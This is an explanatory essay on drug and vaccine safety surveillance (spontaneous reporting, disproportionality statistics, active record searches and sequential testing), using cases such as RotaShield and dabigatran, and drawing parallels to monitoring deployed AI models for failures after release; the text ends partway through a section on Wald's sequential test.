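# Vaccine and drug safety surveillance as a model for monitoring deployed AI

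## Why some harms of drugs and AI models appear only in wide use

Post-market safety surveillance, also called pharmacovigilance, is the monitoring of medicines and vaccines after a regulator has approved them for sale. It exists because trials before approval include far fewer people than later take the product. A harm that affects one person in 50,000 will probably not occur in a trial of 10,000 people, but it will affect about twenty people when a million take the drug. US health agencies use three main tools for this monitoring: statistical screening of the reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers submit, repeated statistical tests on the health records of a known population, and planned queries across large pools of insurance data.

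Developers of AI models have a similar problem. They test a model on thousands or millions of tasks before release, and then users give it far more, including tasks that no tester thought of. Whether the tools used to monitor medicines would also work for AI models depends on which harms those tools have detected and missed, and on whether an AI model has anything that corresponds to a dose, a patient and a diagnosis.

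### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a trial gives a vaccine to n people and none of them suffers a particular harm. The true risk may still be above zero. If each person independently faces a risk p, the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that remains compatible with the clean result, at the conventional 95% level, is the p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

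(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation when n is above about 30. If the true risk were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of trials of this size would include at least one case.

If a trial vaccinates 30,000 people and none of them suffers a particular harm, the upper bound on the rate of that harm is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If ten million people then take the vaccine, as many as 1,000 of them could suffer a harm that never appeared in the trial. Most trials give many participants a placebo, which raises the bound. If only half of the 30,000 get the vaccine, the bound is 3/15,000, or 1 in 5,000.

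A harm that falls mainly on one group is harder still to find. KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries* (2026) includes two examples of harms from Covid-19 vaccines, given by Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist at Texas Children's Hospital. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, affected about 1 in 20,000 young men who received mRNA vaccines, and blood clots affected about 1 in 500,000 recipients of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. A trial that gave an mRNA vaccine to 3,000 young men would have an 86% chance of seeing no myocarditis caused by the vaccine. A trial that gave the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to 30,000 people would have a 94% chance of seeing no clots caused by it.

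All of this assumes that the investigators would have noticed a case if one had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review medical evidence, says that when a trial reports no cases of a harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a six-month trial, however large.

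The same formula applies to tests of an AI model, with test runs in place of people. Ten thousand runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. If users then give the model 10 million tasks a day, there could still be 3,000 failures a day. That figure is a ceiling and the true number may be zero, but the test can't tell the two apart. More testing lowers the ceiling slowly:

| Test runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that could remain, at 10 million tasks a day |
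|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million runs without a failure, equal to three days of real use.

Even these bounds are optimistic for AI, because the rule of three assumes that the test runs are a random sample of later use, and often they aren't. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and the failure depends mostly on the prompt, the developer has sampled only about 100 tasks, and the bound for a new task is nearer 3 in 100. For kinds of use that the test left out, it gives no bound. Drug trials have a similar problem, since volunteers may be healthier than later patients, but human bodies vary less than the things people ask a general-purpose model to do. *Open Problems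 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems depend on context, prompting, the tools users connect to them and other systems downstream. It adds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system.

### Events, exposures and signals

Once a product is in wide use, the new difficulty is that there are many harmful events to examine and most are unrelated to the product. The vocabulary of drug safety exists largely to remind people of this.

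An adverse event is a harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A heart attack the week after a flu shot is an adverse event even if the patient would have had it anyway. An exposure is one unit of use that could cause harm, such as a dose of vaccine, a month on a drug, or perhaps one task that a user gives to an AI model. The risk window is the period after the exposure in which investigators count a harm as possibly caused by it. For a bowel complication after an infant vaccine, this might be days 3 to 14. A wide window includes more coincidences, but a narrow one may miss real cases.

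The background rate is how often an event happens without the product. Multiplying it by the number of exposures gives the number of cases expected by coincidence. If 1 in 100,000 infants develops an illness in any 12-day period, then about five of 500,000 vaccinated infants will develop it during a 12-day risk window even if the vaccine is harmless. Evidence that the vaccine causes the illness would require clearly more than five cases.

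A signal is evidence that a product may be causing a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof. Every quarter, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines, posts a list of potential signals that it is evaluating. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified* explicitly warns that listing a drug does not mean the agency has concluded that the drug carries the risk. If an investigation shows that the product did not cause the harm, the signal is called a false signal.

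### Passive surveillance and the RotaShield vaccine

In passive surveillance, the agency waits for people to report harms. These spontaneous reports of suspected harm come from patients, clinicians, users or manufacturers, and they do not include a count of everyone exposed.

Two American systems work this way. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) since 1990. Anyone may report to it, but health professionals must report certain events, and vaccine manufacturers must report every event they learn of. In the early 2000s it received 10,000 to 15,000 reports a year, about 15% of them serious, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005).

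The counterpart for drugs is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA launched it in September 2012 to replace an older database. In March 2026, the agency moved FAERS data to a new platform, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also displays VAERS data. Before the move, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, covering products from drugs and medical devices to animal food.

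Nobody can read 6 million reports a year one at a time, so analysts screen them by checking whether an event makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. Screening cannot correct for the weaknesses of spontaneous reports. Many people never report, others report coincidences or unconfirmed diagnoses, and the agency does not know how many people used the product. The number of reports can also change for reasons other than harm. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed paying physicians to report suspected vaccine injuries. The physician Jake Scott objected, in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, that such payments will raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise.

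Passive reports can still give the first warning of a real harm. The standard example is RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. The vaccine came into use in the United States in late 1998, recommended for all infants at 2, 4 and 6 months of age, and parents and doctors adopted it quickly. In July 1999 the CDC described 15 infants, all reported to VAERS, who had developed intussusception after the vaccine. Intussusception is a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the intestine slides into another. The CDC called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, recommended that doctors postpone further doses, and began to investigate.

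The studies that followed found that the risk of intussusception on days 3 to 14 after vaccination was more than 20 times higher in vaccinated infants than in unvaccinated ones (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999, after more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose.

The background rate used above, 1 in 100,000 per 12-day window, is a round number for illustration, not a measured rate for intussusception. At that rate, coincidence would produce about 5 cases in the window among 500,000 infants, and a twentyfold risk would produce about 100. The CDC's 15 reports fall between these figures, which is a good reason to investigate further. But nobody could have calculated the true risk from the reports, because nobody knew how many cases had gone unreported. Trials would have struggled to detect a twentyfold risk. It amounts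 to roughly one extra case per 5,000 infants, so a trial that vaccinated 10,000 infants could expect two extra cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

This story can be read as a success or a failure. Scott sees a success because 15 reports were enough to pause a vaccine and comparative studies then settled the matter. Davis, who worked on the monitoring system that came afterwards, puts more weight on the half million infants who had been vaccinated in the meantime. Both readings seem accurate to me, but only the second helps us see how to do better next time.

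### Rofecoxib and the case for searching records

The maker of rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, withdrew the drug from the US market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Davis notes that some critics have argued the unacceptable risk was observable up to four years earlier, and thousands of patients kept taking the drug in the meantime.

Intussusception is rare enough that doctors notice a cluster of cases after a new vaccine. An extra heart attack among patients taking a painkiller does not stand out, because heart attacks are common among the older people who take these drugs. In an invented but plausible example, 1 patient in 100 has a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5 in 100. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would expect 0.75 heart attacks a year among them instead of 0.5, and would have no reason to report anything.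 A one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have about 15 cases against 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The rule of three does not apply here, because it requires a count of zero. Detecting such a harm requires many patients and a fair comparison group.

A fair comparison is also difficult to make. Rofecoxib belonged to a class of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, which doctors tended to prescribe to patients who were already prone to stomach bleeding. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that someone who simply counted bleeds could therefore blame the drug for a risk the patients already had. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

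RotaShield, and later rofecoxib, gave federal agencies reason to look for ways to detect harms closer to real time. This meant active surveillance, or searching the records of a defined population without waiting for reports.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) already had suitable records. The CDC had set it up in 1990 with four health maintenance organizations, which insure and treat their members, so that researchers could link each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses. It now has 13 member sites, 11 of which supply health records, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. Each week, researchers compare the rates of chosen adverse events after a vaccine with the rates in a comparison group.

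The weekly comparison began as an experiment in 2003, after the withdrawal of RotaShield but before that of rofecoxib. CDC and VSD investigators used old VSD data to reconstruct what a monitoring system would have shown if the data had arrived week by week. The reconstruction detected the link between RotaShield and intussusception fairly easily. The investigators had made the test easier by choosing a vaccine whose harm they already knew about, but the result was enough for the VSD to make the method, rapid cycle analysis, part of its regular work in 2005.

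The FDA built the Sentinel System to monitor drugs after a 2007 law required the agency to develop active surveillance. Insurers and health systems hold their own records in a common format, run the FDA's queries on them and return summary results. This lets FDA staff investigate a planned question, such as whether users of one drug have more strokes than users of another, across the records of many millions of people.

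### What an AI developer can see after release

A company that runs its own model learns how the model behaves in use from three main sources. Its logs show what users asked, what the model produced and which tools it called, until the company deletes them. Automated classifiers, which are smaller models or rules that sort text into categories, scan this traffic for problems such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Users also send complaints through a button in the product or by email.

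User complaints are passive surveillance, with the same underreporting as VAERS. A classifier that scans all traffic is closer to the VSD because it covers a defined population of tasks whether or not anyone complains. The developer's logs also supply exact times and the number of exposures, which VAERS lacks. VSD records often show only that a vaccination and an allergic reaction happened on the same day, so a researcher may have to check the medical chart to learn which came first.

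The developer is much worse off in another respect. The VSD can link a vaccination to a later hospital visit because both are in the same person's record, but an AI log usually stops at the model's output. If a program that the model wrote corrupts a company's accounts a month later, or a user follows bad medical advice and falls ill, the log won't show it unless somebody returns to complain. The developer can count many suspicious outputs and still know little about injuries, so it has to decide which logged events to use as a proxy for harm before it can calculate any rate. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no logs of what others do with the model on their own machines.

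## Spontaneous reports and disproportionality analysis

VAERS and FAERS do not record how many people took each product, so analysts compare the reports about one product with the reports about others, a method called disproportionality analysis. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs, people are reporting liver failure unusually often with that drug. The drug may be damaging livers, or a news story may have prompted doctors to report cases they would normally have left unreported.

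### The two-by-two table

Take a database of 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern the drug under study. The analyst sorts every report by drug and by event:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under study | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 98,500 | 99,000 |
| Whole database | 520 | 99,480 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of this drug's reports divided by its share of all other reports:

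PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (500 / 99,000) = 3.96

The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares. It is (a × d) ÷ (b × c), which here is (20 × 98,500) ÷ (980 × 500), or 4.02. The two measures are close when the event makes up a small share of reports and differ more as that share grows. If bleeding made up 60% of the reports for a blood thinner and 5% of the reports for everything else, the PRR would be 12 and the reporting odds ratio 28.5.

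A ratio above 1 can arise by chance, so analysts set thresholds. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists a common rule, which flags a drug-event pair if the PRR is at least 2, the chi-square statistic is at least 4 and there are at least 3 reports of the pair. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. The drug accounts for 1% of all reports, so if it had no connection with the event, it should account for about 1% of the 520 reports of the event, or 5.2. For each of the four cells, the analyst takes the gap between the actual and expected counts, subtracts 0.5 to correct for small numbers, squares the result and divides by the expected count. The cell with 20 reports contributes 14.3² / 5.2 = 39.3, and the other three bring the total to about 40.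 For a single unrelated pair, chi-square would exceed 4 by chance slightly less than one time in twenty.

The example passes easily, but this only gives the pair a statistical flag. Cutroneo and colleagues call this flag a signal of disproportionate reporting and distinguish it from a signal proper. To decide whether the flag is a signal proper, a reviewer checks whether the drug's label already lists the harm, then reads the reports for the dates, the patient's other drugs and illnesses, and the quality of the diagnosis.

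### Small counts and shrinkage

The three-part rule flags many pairs by chance. If the table gives an expected count of 0.7 for a pair and three reports arrive, the PRR is about 4.3 and chi-square about 4.6, so the rule flags the pair. Chance alone would produce three or more reports for 3.4% of such pairs. A large database has many thousands of drug-event pairs, and 10,000 pairs like this one would yield about 340 flags even if every drug were harmless.

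The ratio of observed to expected reports can be especially misleading when there is only one report. If the expected count is 0.02, a single report gives a ratio of 50. The 20 reports in the worked example give a ratio of only 3.8, though they are far stronger evidence.

Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each ratio toward 1 and pulls hardest where there are few reports. The information component (IC), the measure that the World Health Organization's monitoring program uses, is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. An IC of 0 means that reports match expectation, and each additional unit doubles the ratio. The usual version adds one half to both counts:

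IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

For the single report, the ratio inside the brackets falls from 50 to 1.5 / 0.52, or 2.9. For the 20 reports, it falls only from 3.8 to 20.5 / 5.7, or 3.6, so this pair now ranks higher. The added halves represent a starting belief that most pairs are unremarkable, equivalent to having already seen half a report where half a report was expected. This belief changes the ratio much less when there are 20 real reports than when there is one.

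Analysts flag a pair when the lower end of the 95% interval for its IC is above 0. That lower end is about 1.1 for the worked example with 20 reports, −0.5 for the pair with three reports against 0.7 expected, and −2.3 for the pair with a single report, so analysts would flag only the worked example.

The FDA uses the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which uses the database itself to determine the amount of shrinkage. The software calculates the ratio of observed to expected reports for every pair in the database and fits a distribution to the variation in the underlying ratios. It uses that as the starting distribution for each pair and updates it with the pair's own count. The EBGM is the geometric mean of the updated distribution. A pair is flagged if EB05, the lower end of its 90% interval, is at least 2. If most pairs in the database have ratios close to 1, a pair with few reports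 will have an EBGM close to 1 as well.

Shrinkage reduces false alarms from coincidences by requiring more evidence for a flag. It also delays the detection of real harms, because they too start with few reports.

### How reporting habits change the ratio

Statistical corrections of this kind do not help when reports change for reasons unrelated to harm. The worked example below shows how large the effect can be. The drug injures the same number of people in every row.

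| What happens | Event's share of this drug's reports | Event's share of other reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20 of 1,000 | 500 of 99,000 | 3.96 |
| Publicity brings 40 more reports of the event with this drug | 60 of 1,040 | 500 of 99,000 | 11.4 |
| Another product adds 5,000 reports of the event | 20 of 1,000 | 5,500 of 104,000 | 0.38 |
| Users of this drug send 4,000 more reports of mild complaints | 20 of 5,000 | 500 of 99,000 | 0.79 |

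The second row shows stimulated reporting, in which newspaper coverage of the drug leads doctors to report cases they would previously not have reported. Cutroneo and colleagues describe how this can spread to similar products. After the manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that caused muscle breakdown, reports of muscle breakdown increased for other drugs in its class. They add that recent studies have found the problem less important for signal detection than people once thought. Calculating the PRR for each quarter can show whether it jumped after the publicity. But a jump does not rule out a real harm, because newspapers also cover real harms.

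In the third row, reports for the other product lower this one's PRR from 3.96 to 0.38, an effect known as masking. An analyst who trusted the lower figure would think the drug unusually safe. Reports of bleeding with blood thinners can mask a bleeding signal for any other drug that causes bleeding. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Post-mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* raises the same concern about two similar vaccines, each of which is in the other's comparison group. The remedy is to remove the suspected product's reports and recalculate, which restores 3.96 here, but the analyst must first suspect the right product.

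The fourth row is a form of dilution. Reports of the drug's own mild side effects add to its total number of reports, so a serious event makes up a smaller share of them.

Comparing a drug with a narrower group of drugs can correct some distortions and create others. For example, diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so confounding by indication can make a diabetes drug appear to cause it. Comparing the drug only with other diabetes drugs removes much of that bias. But many cancer drugs damage the heart, so comparing a cancer drug only with other cancer drugs can hide the damage it does. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full database and treating narrower comparisons as checks.

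### Why reports do not give a rate

The number of reports equals the number of people who used the drug, times the risk for each of them, times the share of cases reported. Twenty reports could come from 20,000 users with a risk of 1 in 1,000 and every case reported, or from 2 million users with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one case in ten reported. The PRR could be 3.96 in both cases.

The PRR is also not a substitute for relative risk. If one drug has 1,000 reports, 5 of them for liver failure, a second drug with as many users and twice the risk of every harm would collect 2,000 reports, 10 of them for liver failure. The share is 0.5% for both, so disproportionality analysis would not detect the second drug's higher risk. Cutroneo and colleagues report that comparisons of disproportionality measures with relative risks from trials and epidemiological studies have found only weak to moderate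 correlations. They also warn against reading a low ratio as evidence that a drug is safe or protective, since people may be failing to report the event.

Estimates of under-reporting are rough. *Medication errors involving anticoagulants*, a study of Danish incident reports, repeats an estimate that about a third of the major bleeds caused by the blood thinner warfarin are reported to the FDA. A few percent looks more plausible, although the estimate of a third may count reports in some other way. The FDA received 1,106 serious reports of all types about warfarin in 2011 (Journal Watch, 2012), and in the trial that the Danish study cites, 3.36% of warfarin patients had a major bleed each year. At that rate, 1,106 reports could be a third of the major bleeds only if fewer than 100,000 Americans were taking warfarin. Many more probably were, since pharmacies dispensed dabigatran, a newer competitor,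 to about 725,000 patients in its first two years (FDA, 2012). If one million people were taking warfarin, which is probably too low, they would have had about 33,600 major bleeds a year, and 1,106 reports would cover about 3% of them.

An AI developer that counts tasks would at least know the number of exposures, though not the share of harms that users report.

### Dabigatran: many reports, little difference in total bleeding

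The FDA approved dabigatran (Pradaxa) in October 2010 to prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form. Warfarin had been the standard treatment. Every blood thinner causes some bleeding, so the FDA expected reports, but not as many as it received. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013), by Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger of the FDA, described the rate of reported bleeding as unusually high and above warfarin's over the same period. In 2011 dabigatran was the subject of 3,781 serious reports, more than any other drug. They included 2,367 hemorrhages and 542 deaths. Warfarin's 1,106 serious reports included 72 deaths.

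The main trial before approval, with 18,000 patients, had found similar rates of serious bleeding for dabigatran and warfarin. One possible explanation for the bleeding reports was that doctors were giving dabigatran to unsuitable patients. The FDA reviewed the reports and found no sign of this, according to *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (Husten, 2013).

The FDA then turned to Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of its Sentinel System, whose insurance claims showed how many people used each drug. Analysts selected people with atrial fibrillation who had started dabigatran or warfarin between October 2010 and the end of 2011, and who had no record of blood thinner use or bleeding in the previous six months. They then counted hospital diagnoses of bleeding in the brain or digestive tract per 100,000 days of use. The combined rate was 1.8 to 2.6 times higher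 for warfarin than for dabigatran, the opposite of what the spontaneous reports had suggested.

Ross Southworth and colleagues called dabigatran "a salient example of stimulated reporting". Doctors seldom reported bleeding on warfarin, a risk they had known about for decades, but thought it worth reporting on dabigatran because the drug was new. The FDA had already said in 2012 that this made comparing the two drugs' report counts misleading.

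The reversal in the claims data was also partly an artifact, because the Mini-Sentinel analysis did not adjust for differences between patients. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* found that people who started dabigatran tended to be younger than those who started warfarin, with healthier kidneys and hearts and fewer past stomach bleeds. Before any adjustment, the rate of major bleeding in that study was 48 events per 1,000 person-years on dabigatran and 78 on warfarin. Some of that gap came from the differences between the patients.

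A larger study followed. The FDA (2014) compared matched groups among more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over, and its results were mixed:

| Events per 1,000 person-years | Dabigatran | Warfarin | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major bleeding in the digestive tract | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) |
| Bleeding in the brain | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) |
| Stroke from a clot | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
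| Death | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |

A hazard ratio of 1.28 means that, at any given time, a dabigatran patient was 28% more likely to have the event than a comparable warfarin patient. Dabigatran caused more bleeding in the gut than warfarin and much less in the brain, where bleeding is most dangerous. The two kinds of bleeding add up to about the same total, 37.5 for dabigatran and 36.1 for warfarin.

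The claims data therefore did show an excess of one kind of bleeding over warfarin, which the first analysis had missed, probably because its patients were younger and it did not adjust for their health. The reports had been a poor guide to the size of the problem. Dabigatran had three times as many serious reports as warfarin but roughly equal total bleeding, and the FDA could not have learned from the counts that deaths were lower on dabigatran.

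### Clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Spontaneous reports worked much better for the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. On April 13, 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended that doctors pause its use. More than 6.8 million people in the United States had received it, and the agencies had six reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, in patients who also had low platelet levels. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

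Six reports were enough because the combination was so unusual. Platelets help blood to clot, so doctors do not expect a severe clot in someone who is short of them. If 10 people in a million have a clot of this type each year, about 2.6 of 6.8 million people would have one by coincidence within two weeks. Chance would produce six or more about 5% of the time, so six clots alone would be weak evidence. If one in twenty of those patients also had low platelets, the expected number of combined cases would be 0.13, and the probability of six or more would be less than one in 100 million. These background figures are assumptions, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off.

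European regulators had linked the same rare combination to the AstraZeneca vaccine a week earlier, and both vaccines use a modified adenovirus to carry their genetic instructions, so reviewers knew what to look for. The agencies had found 15 cases by the time the pause ended on April 23.

This calculation needed the number of doses, which the government was counting, and a background rate, but no PRR. For drugs, Cutroneo and colleagues consider spontaneous reports the best source for rare, serious events that often have a drug as their cause, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm. They prefer health records for heart attacks or cancer, which are common without any drug. They make an exception for vaccines, since analysts can put reports in context when they know the number of doses and the background rate.

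Analysts who relied on the ratios could have missed a second harm from the same vaccine. In July 2021, US monitoring found about 7 to 8 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, per million doses. The background rate is 10 to 20 cases per million people a year, or roughly 1 to 2 per million in a six-week window, so the reports alone were at least three times the expected number. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, searched 21 years of VAERS data for the link using four measures. No COVID-19 vaccine met the thresholds for all four, although this vaccine's link to the syndrome was already established. Su and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the vaccination campaign brought in millions of reports of other events, and COVID-19 vaccines account for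 81% of the records in their analysis.

### How often flags turn out to be right

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) covers all 603 potential signals from FAERS that the FDA listed publicly between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them. It took action on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label, and took no action on the other 91.

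This high rate is a poor estimate of the share of raw statistical flags that are real (the positive predictive value), because the 603 entries had already passed the FDA's own review. The FDA can also add a warning to a label without proof of cause. Dhodapkar and colleagues therefore looked for independent support. Among the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, they found relevant published research for 57 of the resolved ones. At least one study supported the FDA's action in 17 of those 57 (30%). The Sentinel System had relevant assessments for only four signals, and none supported the action.

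The absence of support may mean that the FDA acted on false signals, or that nobody ran a study capable of detecting the harm. The literature search returned 1,712 publications, 70% of which were case reports or case series, much the same kind of evidence as FAERS reports. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the agency either relied on evidence it did not publish or should have evaluated the signals more fully.

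Evaluations of the raw flags usually test whether an algorithm can rediscover harms that are already on the label. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms*, did this with Korean reports. They tested 101 kinds of event that people had reported after a pneumococcal vaccine. Besides the measures above they used a tree-based scan statistic, which tests groups of related diagnoses together and adjusts for the number of tests. The percentages they published imply that 41 of the 101 events were on the labels, which allows the results to be turned back into counts:

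| Method | Events flagged | Flagged events on the label | Share of the 41 labeled events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information component | 40 | 21 | 51% |
| Tree-based scan statistic | 15 | 13 | 32% |
| EBGM | 1 | 1 | 2% |

The PRR and the reporting odds ratio each flagged 19 events. Cellulitis, a skin infection, was the only event that every method flagged.

Much of this disagreement comes from the thresholds. Lee and colleagues flagged an event if its IC was at least 0, meaning any excess, provided that there were three reports and a modest chi-square. They did not apply the stricter test to the lower end of the interval, but for EBGM they required EB05 to be at least 2. Their database was also small for EBGM, which was designed for tables with millions of cells. When they analyzed one of the two types of pneumococcal vaccine separately, EBGM flagged seven events, up from one for the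 types combined, so deciding what counts as a single product can matter as much as choosing the formula.

The labels are an imperfect reference standard, because an event missing from a label might be an undiscovered harm, and some events are listed as a precaution. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, add that people report established side effects differently from new ones, so a method that is good at rediscovering old harms may not be as good at finding new ones.

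Spontaneous reports remain the main source of warnings. Norén and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019, of which only 2.9% relied on epidemiological data, mostly to check a suspicion that had come from elsewhere. A European project found that searching health records without a prior suspicion produced more false positives than searching case reports did. In another pilot, reviewers assessed about 500 statistical flags from British primary care records, dismissed more than 400 at the first check and found no new adverse reactions among the rest.

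### Published studies and the READUS-PV guideline

Anyone can download FAERS data, and many researchers now publish disproportionality analyses of it. *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 294 positive signals in 10,963 reports for one dose strength of a bone-protecting drug. A clinician can't do much with 294 signals, and regulators rarely take up studies of this kind.

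The more serious complaint is that researchers misinterpret the results of disproportionality analysis. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 randomly selected disproportionality studies. Many overstated the evidence for causation, dealt poorly with bias, or used the results to compare the safety of drugs or advise doctors. These problems were especially noticeable in the abstracts. Another review, of 92 drug safety studies, found that most had not properly adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

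Report counts can also be wrong. The abstract by Su and colleagues refers to 9,755,435 VAERS reports, but their methods section shows that these are event terms from 2,261,706 reports. Doctors, patients and manufacturers may also all report the same case, so when the rule requires only three reports, a single patient can trigger a flag. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, started with 21.6 million FAERS records and removed 3.4 million duplicates, almost one in six.

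In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a reporting guideline called READUS-PV. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes its 14 items for the article and four more for the abstract. The guideline covers how researchers should describe an analysis, not how they should conduct one, so a study can comply with every item and still use a poor comparison group. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a commentary on the guideline, notes that reports are sometimes the main or only evidence about a rare reaction, and argues that researchers must assess them rigorously to avoid reading too much into them.

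Better write-ups also cannot supply information that outside researchers don't have. The public FAERS files leave out the narratives, the free-text accounts of what happened to each patient, because these could identify people. Researchers who want them may have to file a freedom of information request. The six clot reports in 2021 were persuasive because reviewers could see the platelet counts, ages and days since vaccination. A researcher with only the coded fields would have much less evidence to assess.

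## Sequential testing and the MaxSPRT

The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) receives new records every week, and analysts who run an ordinary statistical test each time will raise far more false alarms than the test's stated error rate implies.

### Why weekly tests at 5% raise too many alarms

Type 1 error is the probability that a test signals when there is no effect. Researchers usually set it at 5%, which suits a study that analyzes its data once. Each weekly test of a harmless vaccine adds another chance of a false alarm. If the 52 tests in a year were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

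The real figure is lower, because each week's total includes all the earlier weeks and the tests therefore overlap. For normally distributed data, tested at equal intervals for a difference in either direction, the chances are:

| Number of tests at 5% | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

If the testing never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain. Dividing the 5% equally among 52 tests would keep the total false-alarm probability within 5%, but each test would then need a p-value below 0.1%. That is stricter than necessary, because successive tests share data, and it would delay the detection of real harms. A sequential test uses a threshold that accounts for this overlap, so the total false-alarm probability stays at 5%.

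### Wald's test and the choice of one relative risk

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers later used to monitor production. In drug safety, the test compares two values of the relative risk, which is the rate of an event with the product divided by the rate without it. One value is 1, meaning no effect, and the analyst chooses the other, R. After each batch of data, the analyst divides the probability of the data so far if the relative risk were R by their probability if it were 1. The logarithm of that ratio is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR).

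Counts of rare events roughly follow a Poisson distribution. If coincidence would produce μ events on average, the probability of seeing c events at relative risk R is e^(−Rμ) × (Rμ)^c / c!. Dividing this by the same expression with R = 1 and taking the logarithm gives

LLR = c × ln R − (R − 1) × μ

Each event that occurs adds ln R to the LLR, and each expected event subtracts R − 1. The analyst stops and signals a harm if the LLR reaches an upper limit, or clears the product if it reaches a lower one. The limits depend on the type 1 error and the power, which is the probability of a signal when the harm is real. For a type 1 error of 5% and a power of 80%, they are about ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77 and ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56.

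The weakness of the test is that the user has to choose R without knowing the true risk. Suppose that a vaccine raises the risk by 20%, so that events run at 1.2 times the expected number. For each expected event, the LLR changes on average by:

- 1.2 × ln 1.2 − 0.2 = +0.019, if the analyst chose R = 1.2
- 1.2 × ln 2 − 1 = −0.168, if the analyst chose R = 2

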